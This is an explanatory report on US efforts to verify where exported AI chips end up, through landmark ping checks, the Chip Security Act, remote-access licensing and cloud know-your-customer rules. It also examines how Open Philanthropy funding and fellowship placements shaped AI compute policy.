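Compute thresholds depend on developers reporting their own totals, and export controls depend on chips staying with the buyers named in the paperwork. To check, a government needs to know who holds the chips and who is using them. Researchers have proposed that officials check where exported chips are after the sale, and that cloud companies identify the customers who rent chips from them. The first idea is in the defence bill before Congress in December 2026. The second got as far as a proposed federal rule in January 2024, and the defence bill now addresses the same problem in a different way.

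### From smuggling to location checks

A year after the first export controls, Chinese demand for restricted chips had pushed their prices up sharply. CNAS (2023) examined how many smuggled chips would be too many, how many to expect in the coming years, and which measures could reduce the number at a reasonable cost. In 2022, sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China had already supplied Russia with about $570 million worth of American chips despite sanctions.

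The number of smuggled chips matters because nobody can train a leading model on just a few. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling method. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved when training its largest Llama 3 model, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

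In January 2024 CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed that chips could help enforce the rules. They pointed out that many chips already had useful security features and could, for example, refuse unauthorised software or prove their identity to another computer. Their most ambitious ideas, which would limit what a chip's owner could compute, needed much better protection against tampering. Checking a chip's location is a more modest use of the same features.

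IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) compared ways to verify where a chip is and favoured measuring how long the chip takes to answer a signal, because that is hard to fake. GPS signals are easier to fake and often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Measuring delay is much less precise than GPS, but precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. IAPS also suggested a central registry of chips, as Shavit had, so that regulators would have a record of where each chip should be and could tell if it was somewhere else.

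### How a ping limits a chip's distance

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. It needs "landmark" servers at known locations and chips that each hold a secret key.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which confirms that this particular chip answered.
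4. The landmark's software works out how far the signal could have gone in half that time, since it had to travel there and back.

The random number prevents a smuggler from recording an old answer and replaying it. The last step is a single formula:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here d is the chip's distance from the landmark, v is the signal's speed, and t is the round-trip time.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose an American company has exported a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, about 30 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. If a message from the landmark to the chip and the chip's reply take 4 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. If smugglers took it to Shenzhen, about 2,600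 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

Real networks are slower than this. Over a straight cable with no other delays, the reply from the chip in Johor would arrive in 0.3 milliseconds. But cables take detours, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the distance limit. With 25 extra milliseconds, the landmark could establish only that the chip was within about 2,530 kilometres. That area includes Hainan, so the test could no longer rule out that the chip was in China, even though it was still in Johor.

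All these delays make a chip look farther away than it is. A landmark can therefore send many pings and keep the fastest reply. A landmark close to each data centre helps, because a long route leaves more room for delay.

A careful regulator would also allow for links that are faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly the full speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises every limit by half:

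| Round trip (milliseconds) | Greatest distance through fibre (km) | Greatest distance at the full speed of light (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 300 |
| 4 | 400 | 600 |
| 13 | 1,300 | 1,950 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

Under the stricter assumption, a chip must reply to the landmark in Singapore within about 13 milliseconds to show that it isn't in Hainan. A chip in Johor with a decent connection should easily do so.

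A slow reply or no reply is not evidence of smuggling. A chip may not reply because its owner has switched it off or keeps it on a network with no outside connection. A fast reply is much stronger evidence of the chip's location, but only if the secret key has stayed in the chip. If someone extracted the key, a computer in Johor could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

### Cost and limits

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The two estimates must be for quite different networks. Researchers who demonstrated the method on H100s used servers rented from Google, so a regulator might not need to buy many of its own.

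The cost includes both servers and the work of investigating chips that don't respond. In September 2026 CSET judged the total cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared several methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They favoured a central system of pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads. They considered pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to post chips in for examination. In-person inspections are also reliable, but their cost rises faster than that of pings as companies install more chips.

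CSET was less enthusiastic than IAPS had been. It expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought policymakers had paid too little attention to significant shortcomings that limit the checks' value. A country that adopted the checks would still need investigators, and BIS has few for the number of chips its rules cover.

CSET recommended that regulators let companies choose their own methods at first. After a trial period, BIS could require the best method or keep letting companies choose. A single body should be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales, and reporting chips that turn up elsewhere. CSET wanted a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest in looking for evidence against its own customers.

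### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House on 15 May 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a version in the Senate the same month. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

The May bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export, using whatever techniques were "feasible and appropriate". It did not mention pings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a rewrite dated 15 July 2025, included pings, added audits and company certifications as alternatives, and extended the deadline to a year.

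The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision for the House's defence bill, filed with the U.S. House of Representatives as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares the three main texts, with the March version as Rehman quotes and describes it:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
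|---|---|---|---|
| Basic duty | Chips must have location verification | Chips must have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, as far as practicable | The same mechanism, as far as the department's own study supports it |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with the study due after 210 days |
| Acceptable methods | Not listed | Audits, pings and other options | Audits, company attestations, pings or other methods |
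| Reports of suspected diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | The department must write a reporting duty into its rule | The department may write one |
| Stronger mechanisms later | The department must require those it finds appropriate | The department may require them | The department may require them |

The bill weakened at almost every step. A duty to verify a chip's location became a duty to detect diversion, which an American company operating chips abroad could meet by certifying that none were missing. The June text also let the Commerce Department, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met.

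Some of the changes removed more ambitious research ideas. The May bill required the department to study "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to alter chips that smugglers had acquired. The June text omits both and states that nothing in it directs officials to require a kill switch or physical changes to the hardware.

The March text described the audits as "periodic". Rehman, who writes as a member of the public with no legal background, argued for random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. The bill would permit such visits but not require them. It would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. CSET's central system would be hard to run without such a record.

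The texts contain traces of both the research and the lobbying. The July 2025 draft refers to "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server" using secure software or firmware, which is close to what IAPS had proposed the year before. Network engineers had used "landmark" in this sense long before anyone applied it to AI chips, so the wording suggests a technical source, though not necessarily IAPS. Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is a physicist and could have worked out the method independently. AI Frontiers also mentions a 2025 report, co-written by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, that argued for location checks.

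Transformer reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the committee in July 2025, calling the tracking requirements burdensome and asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. The June 2026 text begins with a study of which mechanisms are feasible and cost-effective, and requires officials to consult the industry. Rehman assumes that industry pressure also extended the deadlines. That is plausible, but the draft with the longer deadline dates from the same month as the letter, so the letter itself may have come too late to influence it. The sponsors may also have decided for themselves that 180 days was too short.

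CSET's report came out more than a year after the July draft, so the published version cannot have been the source of the bill's flexible approach. But it gave lawmakers an independent reason to keep that approach.

### What Nvidia told Foster

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

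Foster has a stake in the matter, but other evidence supports what he said. Transformer reports that Nvidia's chips can already gather the necessary data and prove their identity. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documents describe the required key as already built into the processors. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

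The association may still have a point about scale. In a demonstration, the chip's owner wants it to answer the ping. Nobody has run such a system across millions of chips in dozens of countries, against owners who are trying to defeat it. But this is a better argument for a trial period than for having no requirement.

Nvidia is probably worried about losing customers' trust. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of its chips, and Nvidia has replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. Pings require neither, but foreign customers may not care about the distinction, and some could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Transformer describes Huawei's chips as far behind in quality and quantity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, responds that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal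 what models or data it was processing. It adds that companies like Nvidia already collect much more invasive data on their customers.

Tracking could also make exports easier. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports would let honest owners prove they had not passed their chips on, which would reduce the burden of compliance. Every version of the bill raises the possibility of looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A company that sells chips to Malaysia or the Gulf might prefer tracking to being refused an export licence.

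Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence before it could connect to others. This requirement is much closer to the controls in *Secure, Governable Chips* than anything in the Chip Security Act.

### The smuggling cases

When Congress began work on the bill, Nvidia denied there was a problem. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer lists evidence that chips were being diverted. Vendors at a Shenzhen market were openly selling H100s, prosecutors in Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chip smuggling, and the Financial Times had traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China in three months.

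In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes the indictment as giving the bill new urgency. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill the following week, by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government and by 42 to 0 according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that its chips would not end up with the Chinese army (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

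The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes two alleged schemes that illustrate the difficulty of enforcement. In one, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach new ones. Dummy servers might fool an inspector who counts boxes, but they could not sign a random number from a landmark server. In the other, prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million. The count probably refers to eight-chip servers, since about $283,000 each is far too much for a single chip. The goods in that case were worth more than 13 times IAPS's highest estimate of the annual cost of landmark servers.

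The revelations about Huang in November helped the bill further. Within days of his resignation, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a gap in the chip controls. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. In December Huang told senators that some Nvidia chips had reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance persuaded lawmakers to back bills that had been in preparation for months.

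Researchers had worked out the method by 2024, and the sponsors had a bill by 2025, but as with the other chip measures, outside events determined when Congress took the bill seriously.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Locating a chip does not help if the chip stays where it should be and a customer in China rents it over the internet. In Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a critic of the Chip Security Act argues that a chip's location is meaningful only in context, and that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale. The second objection only partly applies to the bill, which would accept occasional audits and rough distances. The first objection describes a real gap, and researchers had another proposal to address it.

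Brundage and colleagues had briefly mentioned checks on cloud customers in 2020. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim turned this into a full proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, released on 20 October 2023. Like banks, companies that rent out large amounts of compute would have to verify who their customers are, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The duty would apply only above a compute threshold, so that ordinary customers would not notice it, and officials would adjust the threshold over time.

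Egan and Heim argued that renting out chips gives a government finer control than selling them. Officials cannot easily get a chip back once it has left the country, but a cloud company can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

Ten days later, Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to propose a similar rule. Cloud companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services verified customers' identities. Until the department set its own technical conditions, a model counted if training it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign developer could therefore have avoided being reported by using a slower cluster for longer.

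Ten days is very little time for a published paper to change an executive order, though the White House may have seen a draft. Alstott had also recommended in September that owners of large clusters identify customers who run very large jobs. But the customer identification rule comes mainly from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. It told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers to disguise where their attacks came from. The government had therefore decided on customer identification almost three years before Egan and Heim wrote their paper, and Biden's order added a requirement to report on AI training.

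The proposed rule, which BIS published on 29 January 2024, reflects both origins. American cloud companies would have had to collect the name, address, payment details and internet addresses of every foreign customer, however little computing power the customer rented. This requirement came from the 2021 order and contradicted Egan and Heim's plan to leave small customers alone. A separate provision would have required a report within 15 days when a foreign customer trained a large AI model. In practice, a company cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so companies would have had to check more customers than the rule's wording suggested.

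The order probably covered only foreign customers because Biden based this part of it on emergency powers for countering foreign cyberattacks, not on the Defense Production Act. Egan and Heim had wanted the scheme to support both oversight of frontier AI development and enforcement of export controls. A rule about foreign customers could support only the second, since most frontier developers were American.

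BIS took comments until the end of April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department kept a legal basis for requiring customer identification but not the report on AI training.

Neither part of the rule would have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips. American export law covers sending an item abroad, and BIS had long advised companies that renting out computing power is not in itself an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Representative Mike Lawler, would close this gap by letting BIS control access to listed chips over a network as it controls their export. The House passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. Lawler reintroduced it, and the House passed it by a wide margin in January 2026.

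The defence bill released on 8 December 2026 would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. This goes further than Lawler's bill, which would let officials control remote access but not require them to. The defence bill would also bring back customer identification in practice, because a cloud company cannot know whether it needs a licence unless it knows who the customer is, and a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them.

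### Why the defence bill carries them

A bill with little open opposition can still fail in Congress. The Senate has limited time for debate, a single senator can use up days of it, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome determined opponents. The chairman of the relevant committee can also decline to act. Lawler's bill passed the House twice without becoming law, and the unanimous committee vote reported for the Chip Security Act did not make it law either.

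Congress makes time for the National Defense Authorization Act every year because it authorises military pay and equipment. Near the end, leaders from both chambers negotiate a single text, and members then vote for or against all of it. A senator who dislikes chip tracking would have to oppose the whole defence bill to stop it. A measure therefore needs the agreement of the few people who decide what goes into the text. Faisal reports that the last of these people for the chip bills was Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

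Supporters of many other measures also try to pass them through the defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects, one called the Fix Our Forests Act and one called "Other Matters". Shepardson and Freifeld report that it runs to more than 4,000 pages. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) supported adding measures on export finance, organised shoplifting and sharing information about cyberattacks. The House had already passed a version of the shoplifting bill by 348 votes to 60, but its supporters still wanted it included in the defence bill. The House's July version of the defence bill also renewed the Defense Production Act, the basis of Biden's reporting threshold,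 until 2031 (Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026)).

Negotiators can also remove measures from a bill quietly. In August 2025 Huizenga drafted a House amendment to add the Chip Security Act to that year's defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025), but it did not become law. That December, negotiators also took out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China, according to a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). By mid-July 2026, senators planned to include all three chip measures in the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes to the Senate's bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Opponents tried to have them removed again. In November, Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should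 protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

The route also makes it harder to tell what persuaded Congress. Most members who vote for the defence bill will do so for reasons unrelated to chips, so its passage would be weak evidence that they accepted the case for tracking. The committee's vote in March is better evidence because its members were voting only on the tracking bill.

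Shepardson and Freifeld describe the tracking measure in the December text only as new requirements for businesses to track their chips and combat smuggling. On 9 December the defence bill still needed final votes in both chambers. Techkoll mentions fears that leaders might tie the bill to a temporary budget measure, which could raise the risk of a government shutdown. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, the chip measures will lapse, as all unfinished bills do, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

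## Who paid for the research and who moved into government

CSET wrote most of the early research on chip supply chains, and RAND helped with the text of Executive Order 14110. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was a major donor to both. It also paid to place specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics, including Senator Ted Cruz, say that money like this bought policy. The grants and jobs are well documented, but there is far less evidence that a donor decided what any compute rule contained.

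### The grants

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million in January 2019 to launch CSET. It wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected more frequent demands for government action on AI and wanted officials to have good advice. It also worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that CSET might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to AI.

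In 2019, Open Philanthropy also thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. That view is hard to reconcile with the 2022 chip controls, which were meant to preserve as large an American lead as possible. Open Philanthropy may have changed its mind by then, but it was not describing a plan to obtain those controls in 2019.

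Later grants appear on its own site and on the site of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. For example, the first entry for RAND is in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Good Ventures |
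| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support, over three years | Good Ventures |
| Institute for Progress | October 2021 | $2.2 million | Policy research | Open Philanthropy |
| Technology policy fellowship, later Horizon | January 2022 | $2.9 million | First group of fellows | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Progress | 2023 | $9.3 million | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
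| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several programmes, including policy training | Good Ventures |

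The three grants to CSET total $101.9 million, and CSET announced funding of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. RAND received at least $27 million. Only part of this money could have paid for work on compute, because CSET studies AI and security in general and the Institute for Progress also works on immigration and science funding.

Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend each of the RAND gifts. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had written that his leadership was a large part of the case for funding CSET, and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in 2021, and a few months later Open Philanthropy committed another $38.9 million to CSET.

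### How the government borrows staff

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. At first, agencies used it mainly to send their own staff to state and local governments. Since 1975 they have mostly used it to bring in university staff, according to *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

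*Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management, sets out the terms. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The lending organization must have employed the person for at least 90 days and should take them back afterwards. The two sides negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost.

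Federal conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from taking part in a matter in which they, their immediate family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest. OPM's summary does not mention the lending organisation's donors. A researcher on loan from Georgetown could therefore comply with the law while working on rules that affected a company in which Georgetown's donor held shares.

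The law is useful to agencies that cannot hire enough scientists, but few of them use it much. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) looked at four agencies that seemed likely to use it often and found that borrowed staff made up less than 1 per cent of their civilian workforce. It also found that OPM did not know how often the whole government used the scheme. Agencies have not had to send OPM their agreements since 1997. GAO recommended collecting better data, but OPM disagreed, partly because this would create extra work for agencies.

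### Matheny and Buchanan

Before he founded CSET, Matheny directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and then became head of RAND. By September 2023 he was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, according to the letter Cruz sent him a year later, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. He therefore had a formal role at a leading AI company that autumn, while RAND was helping the White House with its order.

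Ben Buchanan taught at Georgetown, studied cybersecurity and international politics, and was part of CSET's founding team. He later directed its CyberAI project. The project had a second donor, the Hewlett Foundation, which granted $2 million for it in November 2019 (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*).

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported on government documents the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan into the White House from CSET and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, not Open Philanthropy.

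The article also quotes the news outlet Semafor, which called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports. It notes that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration, and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the controls. The article's statement that President Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports" is misleading, because he dropped the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule but the 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in place.

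Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and that he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors were dictating anyone's opinions.

The documents show who hired Buchanan and who paid him, but not whether he brought CSET's views into government. The chip rule went against CSET's advice to keep selling AI chips to civilian buyers, so hiring from CSET did not commit the White House to CSET's position. Buchanan may never have agreed with his colleagues on that point.

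Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This is good evidence that RAND supplied analysis for both, but weaker evidence that the analysis changed anything, because Matheny, as RAND's head, had reason to stress its influence when speaking to staff.

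### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays them while they work in government or at think tanks. It began as an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Of the 15 fellows Open Philanthropy named for 2022, ten went to think tanks and other non-profit organisations, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate, including one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office.

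Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the fellowship and then turned it into an independent organisation. He described how it works in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the latest call for applicants:

1. Horizon selects the fellows through written questions, interviews and a paid test.
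2. It trains them part-time for about ten weeks in how government works and how to write for policymakers.
3. Fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. The offices decide whether to make an offer. Most fellows receive more than one and choose among them.
4. Horizon pays the salary, now $130,000 a year for most fellows, and the host directs and supervises the work.

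So neither Horizon nor its donors can assign a fellow to a particular senator. But Horizon decides who enters the pool, which gives it some influence over what kind of expert an office can get for free. It denies screening applicants for their opinions and says it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies.

By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner. Over 90 per cent of the fellowship's alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government.

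Some fellows have worked directly on compute rules. Horizon's profiles describe one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who supported export controls, and another at BIS who studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Senator Jim Banks, whose AI OVERWATCH Act is now in the defence bill, had a fellow in his office in 2025. That August he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

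### The charge that donors bought policy

Critics argue that one donor paid for the research, supported the organisations whose leaders advised the White House, and helped to pay the staff who explained the subject to Congress. Their argument does not require showing that the donor gave anyone orders. A senator who doubted a RAND proposal might have asked the AI fellow in their office for a second opinion without knowing that RAND and the fellow shared a funder.

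The news outlet Politico set out much of this argument in October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings for Fortune. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

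The donors also had money at stake. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Moskovitz's holding in Anthropic had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He would no longer profit personally, but the charity would still gain if Anthropic did well. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders had an interest.

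The critics in Politico's reporting also feared that Congress would spend its time on long-term dangers instead of rules with a more immediate effect on technology companies. A donor can shift Congress's attention in this way without changing anyone's mind, by making experts on one problem much easier to find than experts on another.

In July 2024, Cruz wrote to four agencies to ask how many of their AI staff came through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. In his letter to the Transportation Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that outsiders may have done some of the work under Biden's order, because the agencies had finished a great deal of it after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had used the same act to fund staff in government science offices. In November, Cruz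 asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, the British organisation where Markus Anderljung worked, should have registered as a foreign agent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), GovAI had commented on federal proposals, spoken at a Senate forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington.

Cruz was right that the government kept poor records; GAO had found the same two years earlier. He also concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside, but his main examples were Schmidt and Moskovitz, two wealthy individuals who had made their money at Google and Facebook. His letter to Matheny wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI.

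Cruz's letters also suggest that catastrophic risks did not crowd out everything else. He attacked the administration for its work on algorithmic discrimination and disinformation, and he counted more than 100 actions in the order across many policy areas. The complaint about crowding out is more plausible for Congress, where a handful of senators and their staff set the agenda.

### The reply

The government lacked people who understood the technology. GAO has listed skills gaps across the government as a high-risk problem since 2001. Zwetsloot argued that the public "cannot rely exclusively on companies to govern important technologies", and that officials needed independent expertise to govern them. Without the fellows, a Senate office with a technical question might well have called a company's lobbyist.

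Open Philanthropy also published its grants, with the amounts and reasons, and named the first fellows and their hosts. This makes it hard to describe the network as covert, as Lazzaro did. Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, the Washington Examiner reports. In 2024 Horizon received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings. Both organisations pass on money for other donors, and the filings do not name those donors.

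Donors also tend to choose people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that Matheny was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", so he held that concern before it gave CSET any money. The critics can fairly answer that a wealthy donor who gives a like-minded expert the money for 50 staff makes the expert's opinion far more prominent, even without changing it.

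Only some of the proposed rules could have helped these companies. The reporting duty in the 2023 order applied to the largest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and exempted smaller competitors, so a company trying to hold back its rivals is unlikely to have asked for it. Licences could have protected the leading companies, but the order did not create any.

Chip controls are a better example for the critics. They cost Nvidia sales, but they also hinder Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has lobbied to keep them. The timing weakens the critics' suspicion, though, because the first restrictions on chips for Chinese supercomputers and CSET's first advice on chipmaking equipment both came more than a year before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

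### What companies spent

Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022, 5 per cent more than the year before. The chipmaker Intel increased its lobbying budget by 72 per cent. Open Philanthropy's listed grants to CSET and RAND averaged about $20 million a year from 2019 to mid-2025, less than a third of what the five companies spent on lobbying in 2022.

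The companies, however, were also lobbying on tax, competition, privacy and other issues, and federal disclosures do not break down their spending by issue. Intel's increase came in the year Congress approved subsidies for chip factories. On AI policy alone, philanthropists may well have spent more than companies did in 2022. Most compute rules came later, when the companies had much more to gain or lose from them.

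Companies also influenced policy in ways that lobbying totals don't include. Some of their employees co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and the White House based part of its order on promises the companies had made.

### Telling purchased influence from supplied expertise

Shared funding is weak evidence on its own that a donor was trying to buy a policy. A donor who only wanted officials to be better informed would also fund well-connected researchers and place staff in offices that work on AI.

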